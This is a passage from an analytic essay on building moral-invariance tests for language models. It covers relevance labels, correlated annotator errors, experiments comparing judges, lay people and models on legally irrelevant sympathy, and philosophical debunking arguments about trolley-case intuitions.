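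The similarity between lists for different stories is a low baseline, though, because two lists for the same story will resemble each other more than that even if the noise has changed some features. It would be better to compare two lists for the same unaltered story, which would show how much a model's answers vary without noise. The researchers could calculate this because they collected three responses to each version.

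One of the stories shows what the measure can miss. Anika Patel wants to pay an agency to care for ageing relatives, while her father insists that the family should share the work. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, clinking cups and the fact that Anika works as a nurse. The clock is surely irrelevant, but her job may matter, since she has skills that her relatives need and may already spend her days caring for others. The word filter is poor at catching such errors, because adding enough details like the clock and cups will lower the ratio of moral words whatever else the edit adds.

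Suppose a tested model lists nine features for the original story. For the noisy version it lists the same nine, each with a similarity of 0.87, and a tenth about Anika's training, whose closest match has a similarity of 0.65. The average is 0.848, only 0.022 lower than without the tenth feature and well within the range that Kilov and colleagues interpret as stable. The measure would not detect the new feature, whether adding it was a fault or a sensible response.

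Noise significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect real moral shifts.

A stable list doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. In one of Shaw and colleagues' experiments, unpleasant stories raised the average probability of calling an action wrong from 12% to 33% for Qwen3-4B, a small model, but only from 29% to 33% for GPT-4.1. MORPH-1K uses stories from the same set but doesn't collect verdicts.

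### The circularity that remains

Kilov and colleagues removed the model that judges answers but kept a model that decides what is irrelevant. That model, GPT-5.4, wrote the irrelevant details and was also one of the eight tested models. It gained no obvious advantage, since its average similarity of 0.83 was only the sixth highest. But it also had one of the lowest floors, and ranked by distance above the floor it would be among the top four. The embedding model and the tested model with the highest floor both belong to the Qwen family, but the study cannot show whether the shared family is connected to the high floor.

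A mistake that all eight models share would be harder to detect than favouritism towards GPT-5.4. If every model treats a nurse's job as irrelevant to family care, the lists stay the same and all eight pass. Only the experts' check could reveal this, and it covered 3% of the stories.

### Audits, other annotators and human decisions

A tester can reduce the risk by having people audit a random sample of the labels. If auditors find no errors in n labels, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. With the illustrative f and r, each percentage point of wrong labels adds about 0.8 points to the flip rate, so keeping the distortion below one point would take about 235 checks without an error. The auditors should label each feature before seeing the model's label. They should also check features that the model labelled relevant, because some of them may actually be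 irrelevant.

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating model judges against correct answers separately for each pair of judge and tested model. For relevance labels, the tester could check whether each tested model makes the same mistakes that the auditors found. Someone must still choose the auditors, and a panel of lawyers might correct different labels than a panel of citizens would.

Adding annotators from other model families helps less than one might hope. In Kim's data, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in another, with other factors held constant. Most of the overlap therefore remains when a tester switches companies. For n annotators whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent annotators they are worth:

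effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 3.6 independent annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Disagreement between annotators is still useful because it identifies edits that people should examine. Unanimity is much weaker evidence that a label is right than it would be if the annotators were independent. The tester should also exclude the annotators from the models being tested, which MORPH-1K did not do.

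The safest arrangement is to have models propose edits and people label them. Errors that models share matter less in this arrangement, because the tester can collect proposals from every model instead of taking a vote. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, far more than the majority vote got right. People would have to pick out the good proposals, but that is easier than inventing thousands of edits. Arbel's finding that models detect the factors people use, even when the models underweight them, also suggests that models would be good at proposing edits. People should still be able to add edits that every model overlooked.

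## Do judges ignore irrelevant facts better than lay people?

If people have the final say on labels that models propose, a tester still has to decide which people to ask. A common argument for asking lawyers about a legal test is that training and practice teach them to set aside extra-legal factors, meaning facts about a case or its participants that the law does not allow to affect the outcome. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence, who run controlled studies of how people apply legal concepts, can check this by giving everyone the same case, changing one fact for some of them and comparing the decisions. This amounts to an invariance test on people.

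For any group of people, let

shift = |P(ruling against the defendant, version A) − P(ruling against the defendant, version B)|,

where the two versions differ only in an extra-legal factor. Friends of experts expect a smaller shift among judges than among lay people. Friends of surveys expect no difference, or a larger shift among judges. If the shift were 20 points for lay people and 5 for judges, a tester would have a good reason to prefer judges. A good study also varies something that ought to matter, such as a precedent, to catch people who rule the same way whatever the facts.

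Several of the best-known studies tested judges without testing any lay people, which leaves half of the comparison open.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood issue of law. The researchers varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

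The precedent had no detectable effect, but the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, had a large one. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

Only 31 judges took part, so about 15 or 16 judged each defendant. With groups that small, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way, so the true effect of sympathy could be modest or very large. For the same reason, the precedent could have shifted decisions by 30 points without the experiment detecting it.

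The judges' indifference to the precedent may also have an innocent explanation. The researchers call the precedent weak. Spamann and Kloehn's *Experimental Investigation of Legal Reasoning and Judicial Decision-making*, an early description of the project, explains that the judges could look up the tribunal's law but did not already know it. An American judge may have little sense of how strongly an earlier decision binds such a court, although that doesn't explain why the defendant's character mattered.

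### Students and language models on the same case

The same researchers gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that, unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong link to sympathy. The two groups also differed in how they consulted the documents and in the written reasons they gave.

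In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They tried to make it act more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

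*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), a second experiment on judges, complicates the answer. In it, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident case. Some worked under a rule and others under a standard, which leaves more to judgment. A rule might pick the state where the accident happened, and a standard the state with the closest connection to it. The researchers also varied which outcome the law favoured and which party attracted sympathy. They had registered their design in advance, and found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did.

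Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on this case for a 2026 paper, *Silicon Formalism*. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes.

One experiment found that judges respond strongly to sympathy, and a larger one found no sign that they do. The finding that law has only a weak influence on judges has held up better. *Judges in the lab: no precedent effects, no common/civil law differences* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to judges in both common-law and civil-law countries and found no effect of precedent and no difference between the two systems. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial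 Decision-Making*, review the few direct tests and call the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak". This may be more worrying than the sympathy result for someone who wants judges to label which features are relevant, because judges are supposed to notice the facts and authorities that count as well as ignore the rest.

### A father, a killer and a forged visa

*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tested far more judges. It used six hypothetical cases and collected answers at 18 judicial education sessions between 2008 and 2013. The judges answered anonymously before they heard what the research was about, and each saw only one version of a case.

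The first case went to 508 judges. A Peruvian man had bought a forged US entry visa and pasted it into his genuine passport. The legal question was whether this counted as forging an identification document. In one version, a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money. In the other, he wanted to earn enough to pay for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Of the judges who read about the father, 44% ruled that he had committed forgery, compared with 60% of those who read about the man hired by the cartel.

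That is a shift of 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. This is better evidence that sympathy can influence a judge's reading of the law than the war-crimes appeal, because the sample is larger. No lay people took part, so we don't know whether they would have shifted more. However, Wistrich and colleagues cite older research by Kalven and Zeisel, who compared the verdicts of judges and juries in criminal trials and attributed roughly 20% of the disagreements to the jury's sympathies. This suggests that sympathy sometimes moves jurors when it doesn't move the judge.

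In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues point out that a few of the supposedly irrelevant facts in the other cases were legally relevant. One case concerned a law that allowed marijuana for a "serious or debilitating" medical condition. The sympathetic defendant had severe pain from bone cancer, and the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures that were "not debilitating". A judge who treated them differently may have been applying the statute. In a bankruptcy case, the debtor's reasons for borrowing affected how believable it was that he had not intended fraud. In the terms of an invariance test, these facts were mislabelled as irrelevant, which produced false alarms about judges.

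The visa case survives this objection, because neither a sick daughter nor a cartel's commission changes what the man did to his passport.

### Where judges resisted and the public did not

The study by Kahan and colleagues is one of the few that gave judges and lay people the same cases to decide. The participants were 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. Everyone answered a few questions about their values, such as whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, and decided two cases that depended on an ambiguous statute.

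In one case, the defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, where the law forbade depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information and claimed not to know that this was illegal. Depending on the version, the information went to a family planning centre that offered abortion services or to a pro-life one.

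Members of the public split according to their values, and the law students split only modestly less. Judges with opposing values reached similar decisions, and so did lawyers. The judges were as polarised over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana as their values would predict, so unusual moderation does not explain their agreement on the legal questions. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal experience trains people to see what matters in a legal problem, an ability that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". They also conclude that this ability does not keep people's values from influencing their judgment outside the law.

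This is the best result for those who favor experts, and the study's design is stronger than it first appears because it tested for a gap between people with different values. The researchers, who included five lawyers or legal scholars and a judge, decided for themselves that the defendants' identity was legally irrelevant. Someone could dispute that, since leaving water for strangers is arguably more like abandoning it than leaving it for your own crew. But if identity did matter legally, it should have moved egalitarian and hierarchical judges in the same direction, without creating a gap between them.

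The same feature prevents the study from detecting a bias that judges of all political views share. If nearly every judge pities a father with a dying child, judges in every political camp will bend the law for him, and a comparison between camps will show no difference. Kahan's result and the visa result are therefore compatible, because judges may be good at resisting the influence of their politics but still be swayed by a sympathy they share.

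Because the judges' advantage was limited to legal questions, their training may not help them label a bail feature as relevant or irrelevant when the dispute is about risk. Many disputes in the COMPAS survey seemed to be of this kind, and Kahan's judges split on risks like everyone else.

### Other comparisons of lay and professional judgment

In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues asked people in 15 countries whether someone had broken a rule when the rule's wording and purpose conflicted. Most people tended to follow the wording, but how strongly they did so varied a good deal between countries, because their moral opinion of the act influenced them more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard their moral opinion of the act, and they stayed closer to the text.

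Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared lay people and legal professionals, including judges, with three language models in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. In each case, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. The human participants balanced the two. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. These prompts worked slightly better than similar ones did for Posner and Saran, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

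These findings don't support a general rule about experts. Legal professionals followed the text of a rule more closely than lay people did, but they also took justice into account when a case called for it. Law students are a poor proxy for either group, because they responded like the public in Kahan's study and like GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. Holste and Spamann argue that only fairly realistic experiments on real judges tell us much about judging, because lay people mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. They would presumably give less weight to a short vignette even when judges answer it.

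### Stated and revealed relevance

We can ask judges whether a feature should count (stated relevance), or work out from a set of their verdicts whether it did (revealed relevance).

Judges say almost unanimously that sympathy should not affect their rulings. The federal judicial oath promises justice "without respect to persons". When Elena Kagan was asked at her 2010 Senate hearing whether a judge might ever rely on feelings in a very close case, she answered that "it's law all the way down." Wistrich and colleagues collected many similar statements and found one clear exception in Justice William Brennan, who thought that a judge's passionate responses were a desirable part of judging. The verdicts in the visa and war-crimes experiments show a different pattern. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's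 character.

For most tests, a relevance label should record what people say is relevant rather than what influences their decisions. A tester who took labels from the 31 judges' verdicts would mark the defendant's character relevant and the precedent irrelevant, but the judges' own reasons support neither label. Judges who pity the father can still correctly label his daughter's illness irrelevant to forgery, just as philosophers swayed by the order of cases can still label that order irrelevant. However, experts' stated views can conflict, as the human rights lawyers' did.

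Labels taken from past rulings also depend on who made the rulings. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Small sets of rules could reproduce most magistrates' decisions well. Age, previous warrants and certain types of crime mattered to nearly all the magistrates, but they used these facts differently. A magistrate reached the same outcome on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of the cases involving people aged 24 or younger. So whether a tester treated youth as relevant to bail, and in which direction, would depend on whose rulings they used.

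Court records also leave out much of what a magistrate hears. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good models. The researchers read the files for a sample of these cases, and every one involved a data error, charges outside the county, or a detail of the case missing from the database. A tester who had only the database might have thought these decisions were arbitrary.

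Posner's lecture may explain why language models resemble law students here. Models learn law largely from published opinions, which give what he calls the "official story" of judging and omit the motives and pressures behind decisions. If he is right, GPT-4o faithfully reproduces the standards of relevance that judges state, including those they don't follow themselves.

### Error or discretion?

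In their summary, Posner and Saran treat the judges' departures from the law as a strength. Experienced judges generally judge better than students. If experienced judges depart from strict law and students don't, then knowing when to depart is probably part of judging well, and GPT-4o lacks that skill. *Silicon Formalism* makes the point more carefully. It counts any departure from the law as an error, but concedes that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion the standard allows.

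The first argument assumes what it needs to prove. If a surgeon with thirty years' experience washes her hands less often than a student, that doesn't show that handwashing is unimportant, even if she is the better surgeon. Similarly, experience could improve a judge's work in most respects without correcting a tendency to be swayed by irrelevant facts, and could even cause that tendency.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give a helpful way to state the disagreement. They describe a judge's prediction of whether someone will reoffend as

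Ŷ = g(X, U, ε),

where X is the recorded facts, U is useful information that the record lacks, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner. The two readings disagree about whether sympathy belongs in U or in ε. For reoffending, data could in principle decide. If judges who respond to a burglar's childhood in foster care predict reoffending better than judges who ignore it, the childhood was useful information for that purpose. Nothing comparable exists for the question of whether a pasted visa is forgery, because no later event reveals the right answer.

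Other experiments could still narrow the disagreement.

| Experiment | If sympathy is an error | If sympathy is sound discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Show judges both versions of the case together | Most give the same ruling in both | Most keep the difference and defend it |
| Ask for a ruling on the law and, separately, a sentence | Sympathy affects both | Sympathy affects only the sentence |
| Replace the sick daughter with good looks | The ruling still shifts | The shift disappears |
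| Compare a strict rule with a flexible standard | The shift is similar under both | The shift is larger under the standard |

The existing results suggest that judges who respond to irrelevant facts are making an error, at least on questions of law. The visa ruling concerned the meaning of a statute, and it is hard to see what discretion a judge has there to treat the father's act differently from the cartel man's. Even Judge Denny Chin, in an essay called *Sentencing: A Role for Empathy*, wrote that empathy should play no part in deciding what the law is. The federal judges in the visa experiment could also be lenient lawfully through the sentence they set, and 7 of the 21 who ruled against the father went below the recommended minimum of six months. The state judges could only dismiss the charge or let it proceed to an almost certain conviction, so some may have stretched the definition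 of forgery because they had no other way to be lenient. If so, letting them set a sentence too should reduce the shift in their rulings.

The judges in the war-crimes appeal did not mention mercy in their written reasons, which also suggests error rather than discretion, though less clearly. Judges who were exercising discretion might be expected to explain it, but a judge who believes that mercy was right also knows that an opinion is not supposed to mention it. The side-by-side test would help here if judges answered anonymously, although people who see both versions may give matching answers just to look consistent. Whether sympathy affects judges differently under rules and standards remains open, because Klerman and Spamann tested both and found no effect of sympathy under either.

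Even a clear result would show only whether judges stand by their responses to sympathy. A tester also has to decide whether a legal system should allow those responses, which depends on the proper role of judges, before scoring a model. The war-crimes defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which earns a perfect score if the tester labels his character irrelevant but counts as a fault if the tester sides with Brennan and labels it relevant.

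## Can an intuition that a feature matters be discredited?

A tester who labels the father's sick daughter irrelevant to forgery needs an answer for people like Justice Brennan, who valued a judge's feelings. The tester might argue that humans evolved to protect children, so judges would pity a desperate father whether or not pity was a good guide to justice, and their pity is therefore no evidence that the daughter matters. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It attacks an intuition (a judgment that seems right without conscious reasoning) by pointing to its causes.

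Guy Kahane set out the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. People have the intuition because of some process X.
2. X does not track moral truth, so it would have produced the intuition whether or not the intuition was correct.
3. Therefore the intuition gives no support to what it seems to show.

The conclusion is that the intuition is not evidence, though it may still be true. Similarly, a stopped clock may show the right time, but nobody can learn the time from it. The argument doesn't affect any independent reason for believing the same thing.

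### Debunking everything or only some things

The most ambitious version of this argument applies to all values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. She sees this as a problem for realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists who see no connection between evolution and those truths have to treat any match between the truths and our values as luck. Realists who claim that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect moral truth have to defend that as a biological claim. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, in which ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring was right. She rejects realism but does not conclude that nothing matters.

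A global argument can't help a tester choose between features. If it removes the support for thinking that a burglar's childhood matters, it also removes the support for thinking that his ethnicity doesn't. The tester needs a selective argument, which discredits some intuitions but not others.

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gave an evolutionary explanation of why most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man off the bridge. He suggested that probably no principle justifies the difference. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans developed a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence. Throwing a railway switch resembles nothing our ancestors did and doesn't set off the reaction. Singer argued that it has no moral importance that one way of killing was possible a million years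 ago and the other became possible only in the last two hundred years.

More broadly, Singer criticized John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust their theories and their considered judgments until the two fit. He saw little point in fitting a theory to judgments left over from our evolutionary history.

### The effect of pushing

The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose early brain-imaging work Singer relied on, later developed the best-tested selective argument. He argues that people's judgments about the footbridge case respond to physical force, which is morally irrelevant in itself, so the judgments are unreliable to that extent.

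The main evidence comes from *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009), a study designed to separate three features of pushing a man off a bridge: standing near him, touching him, and moving him with one's own muscles, which the study calls personal force. Members of the public in New York and Boston each read one of four versions of the case and said whether the action was morally acceptable. Greene's unfinished *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010) gives the share who said yes.

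| How the man falls | Agent nearby | Touch | Personal force | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 33% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch beside him | Yes | No | No | 59% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Touch and distance made no significant difference, but force did. With 72 people reading about the pole and 160 about the nearby switch, the gap of 26 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. On a nine-point scale of acceptability, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40). If answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from one group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other is

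P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.40 this is about 61%, compared with 50% if force had no effect.

A second experiment with 91 people used a speedboat problem, in which an agent can save five drowning swimmers only by lightening the boat, and so removes a passenger who cannot swim. Pushing the passenger off with an oar got about the same ratings as pushing him by hand, but accelerating so that he tumbled off the back got higher ratings (d = 0.69).

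Force affected people's judgments only in combination with intention. When an agent running to reach a switch knocked a man off a narrow bridge as a side effect, people judged this about as acceptable as killing someone by diverting a trolley. They judged it less acceptable when the agent deliberately pushed the man out of the way.

The effect of force has replicated well. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found the effect in every group of cultures it compared. The interaction between force and intention appeared in Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

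So force accounts for only part of people's objection to killing the man. About 69% rejected pushing him by hand, and 41% rejected dropping him through a trapdoor from nearby. Even if we discount everything that depends on force, roughly three-fifths of the opposition remains.

The results also don't show which answer is mistaken. If force is irrelevant, the pole and the trapdoor should get the same verdict, which could be that both are wrong. Someone who thinks so can say a switch makes killing feel less wrong than it is, and that the 59% who accepted the trapdoor are the ones whose emotions misled them. Fluri's consistency rule has the same limit, because two conflicting answers show that at least one is wrong but not which.

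### Berker's objection

The philosopher Selim Berker argues that psychology does little to discredit moral intuitions. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) first rejects three simple arguments for distrusting an intuition. The first is that it comes from emotion, but many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. The second is that it is a rough mental shortcut that often goes wrong, but to know that a shortcut goes wrong we have to know the right answers, and people disagree about those in ethics. The third is that it is a product of evolution, but the same could be said of the intuition that more deaths are worse than fewer.

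That leaves the argument from irrelevant factors, which Berker considers the best of them. He objects that its crucial premise, that force is irrelevant, is itself a moral intuition rather than an experimental finding. Brain scans won't persuade us unless we accept that premise, and once we do, we can criticise judgments based on force even if we don't know which parts of the brain produced them or how they evolved.

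Berker also doubted that the relevant factor was force. Greene's early studies classed a dilemma as personal if the agent caused serious harm to a particular person and did not merely redirect an existing threat. In Frances Kamm's "Lazy Susan" case, a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable, and an agent can save them by pushing the turntable round, which crushes a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's criteria, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Berker suspected that the real factor behind such judgments, once found, might no longer look irrelevant.

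Finally, he objected that the argument can also be used against consequentialism (the view that only outcomes determine what is right). Critics can say that consequentialist judgments leave out things that matter, such as the difference between one person's loss and another's gain. The two sides are then back to arguing about which features are relevant.

### Where Greene's replies succeed

Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless. He compares it with research on juries. Suppose studies show that a defendant's race affects verdicts in capital cases. We can conclude that some of the verdicts are unfair only if we also believe that race should not count, and that belief doesn't come from the studies. But the studies still contribute, because without them we might have thought that the juries were fair.

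This reply is convincing. A moral premise defines what would be a fault, and the experiment shows whether people commit it. Similarly, in an invariance test, the label defines the fault and the model's answers show whether the model commits it.

Greene also has a good answer to the doubt about which factor drives people's judgments. The pole and the nearby switch both use the man's body to stop the trolley, so a difference in intention cannot explain why people judge them differently. Greene and colleagues also asked participants how likely the plan was to work in real life, in case people disapproved of pushing because they expected it to fail. Controlling for those expectations reduced the gap between the ordinary switch case and the footbridge by only about 10%, according to the notes. The later findings also fit the Lazy Susan case, where the bystander's death is a side effect and force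 should therefore make little difference.

Other interpretations remain possible. Greene and colleagues mention that pushing lets the victim and the agent react to each other, and the four footbridge versions did not include two variations that Berker wanted to see, in which the agent threatens the man with a knife or tricks him into stepping back. But it is hard to see why killing a man with a pole should be morally worse than killing him with a trapdoor. Berker himself writes that no reasonable philosopher would find a moral difference between harming someone with bare hands and harming them from a distance.

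Greene is less successful in defending consequentialism. He argues that an automatic emotional response usually drives the refusal to push, while consequentialists consciously count the deaths and ignore everything else, so force cannot mislead them. This may be true, but it does not answer Berker's critic, who said that consequentialists overlook relevant features. Somebody who attends only to the number of deaths will overlook any other feature that matters.

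The evidence for two processes is also mixed. Singer relied on a report that people who approved of pushing took longer to answer, as if they had reasoned their way past an emotion. Berker pointed out that the result depended on easy cases, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building, which most people rejected quickly. Greene concedes that those response times don't support the theory and relies instead on later work, including a 2008 study in which a distracting task slowed consequentialist answers but not the others. However, the distraction did not make consequentialist answers less common. Berker considers this evidence against the theory, but Greene does not.

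Greene developed the argument further in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), which argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. The title compares automatic moral responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions and badly in unusual ones. Greene (2016) calls his method "double-wide reflective equilibrium" because it adds scientific knowledge of our own minds to the judgments and theories that have to fit together. Used this way, psychology is one consideration among several, which is easier to defend than the claim that it settles the dispute.

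### Doubt that spreads and doubt that never ends

A selective argument has to discredit some intuitions without discrediting the ones its author wants to keep. Kahane argues that evolutionary arguments have trouble doing this. Evolution can explain utilitarians' belief that pain is bad and pleasure good at least as easily as it explains the reluctance to push a stranger, since animals that didn't mind injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits that reluctance, it seems to discredit the utilitarians' belief too, and the selective argument becomes a global one.

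Singer anticipated the problem. He thinks the belief that five deaths are worse than one is a "rational intuition", because natural selection gave people no general love of mankind. This might protect the idea that everyone counts equally, but not the idea that death or suffering is bad, which the utilitarian also needs. And Singer can't call the intuition rational just because it seems obviously true, since most people also find it obviously true that one should not push the man.

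The same difficulty arises in another of Greene's examples. A half-brother and half-sister in Britain met as adults and fell in love. Suppose that both have been sterilised, so they will have no children. If people disapprove of incest because it gave our ancestors' children genetic diseases, the disapproval seems to have no basis in this case. Greene cautiously concludes that we have no reason to think the relationship wrong if it does no harm and nobody can justify condemning it without relying on intuition. But few moral beliefs can be justified without relying on intuition. Most people could not justify even the belief that suffering is bad in this way.

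The argument about force is harder to extend to other moral beliefs than the evolutionary arguments are. It relies on the claim that people's reaction responds to something that shouldn't count, not on where the reaction came from. The belief that pain is bad doesn't respond to force, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

Regina Rini's objection in *Debunking Debunking* (2016) applies to both kinds. To say that a psychological process fails to track moral truth, the debunker has to make a moral judgment. That judgment also came from a psychological process, and deciding whether that process tracks moral truth requires another moral judgment, which raises the same question, and so on without end. Rini argues that debunkers cannot simply stop asking the question, because they insisted on checking where judgments come from.

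The regress is a serious problem for Singer, who hoped to separate judgments with a rational basis from those we owe to evolution and culture. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to show that an opponent's beliefs conflict. If you and I both think that force is irrelevant, I can point out that your verdicts depend on it without first proving that our shared belief has respectable origins. You could resolve the conflict by deciding that force matters after all, but you could not consistently keep both the belief and the verdicts. This argument achieves less than Singer wanted, and it persuades only people who accept that force is irrelevant.

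### When the cause turns out to be weak

Debunkers can also be wrong about the psychology. For years, their favourite example of an irrelevant influence was incidental disgust, meaning disgust at something unrelated to the case being judged, such as a foul smell in the room. Several experiments had found that it made people condemn others more harshly. Nobody thinks a smell affects whether an act is wrong, so their moral premise was secure.

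There is little support for the causal premise, that disgust unrelated to an act makes people judge the act more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = 0.11. By the earlier formula, a disgusted person would judge more harshly than an undisgusted one about 53% of the time. After they corrected for publication bias (journals' tendency to print positive results), the estimate was −0.01, which is essentially zero.

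The average effect had been largest for tastes and smells, so an effect of those still seemed possible. One well-known experiment had found harsher moral judgments among people who drank something bitter, but it had only 57 participants. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found little or no support for the effect. These results concern disgust from a source other than the act being judged. Disgust at the act itself may still influence people's judgments, but it is harder to call irrelevant because it may be a response to something bad about the act.

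Victor Kumar and Joshua May argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019) that sweeping debunking arguments face a dilemma. Either the influence in question is not a main basis for the belief, so removing it would leave the belief mostly intact, or it is a main basis but doesn't make the belief unjustified. Incidental disgust clearly fits the first case. Emotion in general may fit the second, since compassion for a victim is often a response to real harm. They think debunking can still succeed against particular beliefs if someone shows both that the influence is large and that it ought not to count.

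Their dilemma is a good test of any selective argument, and the argument about force passes it better than most. A factor that nearly doubles approval has a substantial influence, and few people will defend it once they notice it. But the argument discredits only the distinction people draw between pushing and dropping. Someone who believes it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, by any means, can accept the whole argument and keep that belief.

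### From a debunking argument to a label

A tester can use these arguments on raters whose verdicts conflict with their own principles. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who recognise the role of force in their judgments often reject it as irrelevant. One participant admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing.

Suppose a tester edits the footbridge case to replace the push with a trapdoor. If the labels came from people's verdicts, the edit would count as relevant, since approval rises from about a third to well over half. The tester could instead show each rater both versions, point out the difference and ask whether it should affect the answer. If most say no, the experiment gives the tester a good reason to trust that answer over the verdicts and label the edit irrelevant. The tester doesn't have to settle the dispute between consequentialists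 and their critics over whether killing the man is right, because the label only requires that both versions get the same answer.

A rater may abandon a feature only because they cannot explain on the spot why it matters, not because they believe it is irrelevant. Asking again a few days later would help to distinguish these reasons. The question also has to specify which judgment the feature is supposed to affect. Singer notes that we might not want to praise people who are capable of pushing strangers off bridges, so force could be irrelevant to whether the act is permissible but relevant to what it reveals about the person.

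Psychology can also suggest edits to test scenarios. Berker allows that brain research could hint at which features people respond to, although it could not show whether those features matter. Before the experiments, few testers would have thought to edit a scenario so that a person uses a pole instead of their hands, and then a switch instead of the pole.

None of this helps with the burglar's years in foster care if raters believe, after reflection, that a hard childhood lessens blame. Their verdicts agree with their principles, so there is no inconsistency to expose, even if a tester can correctly trace their sympathy to an evolved concern for children. The tester could call that sympathy a distortion only by assuming that the childhood is irrelevant, which is the label in dispute. If Berker is right, more research into the causes of sympathy won't establish that it is. In the visa case,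 too, the reason to label the daughter's illness irrelevant is that it has no bearing on what her father did to his passport. A tester can give Brennan that reason without explaining why judges feel pity.

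## Majority vote or recorded disagreement

If raters still disagree about the burglar's childhood after reflection, the tester has to turn their conflicting answers into a label the test can use. Most testers take a majority vote. They can instead use a soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer.

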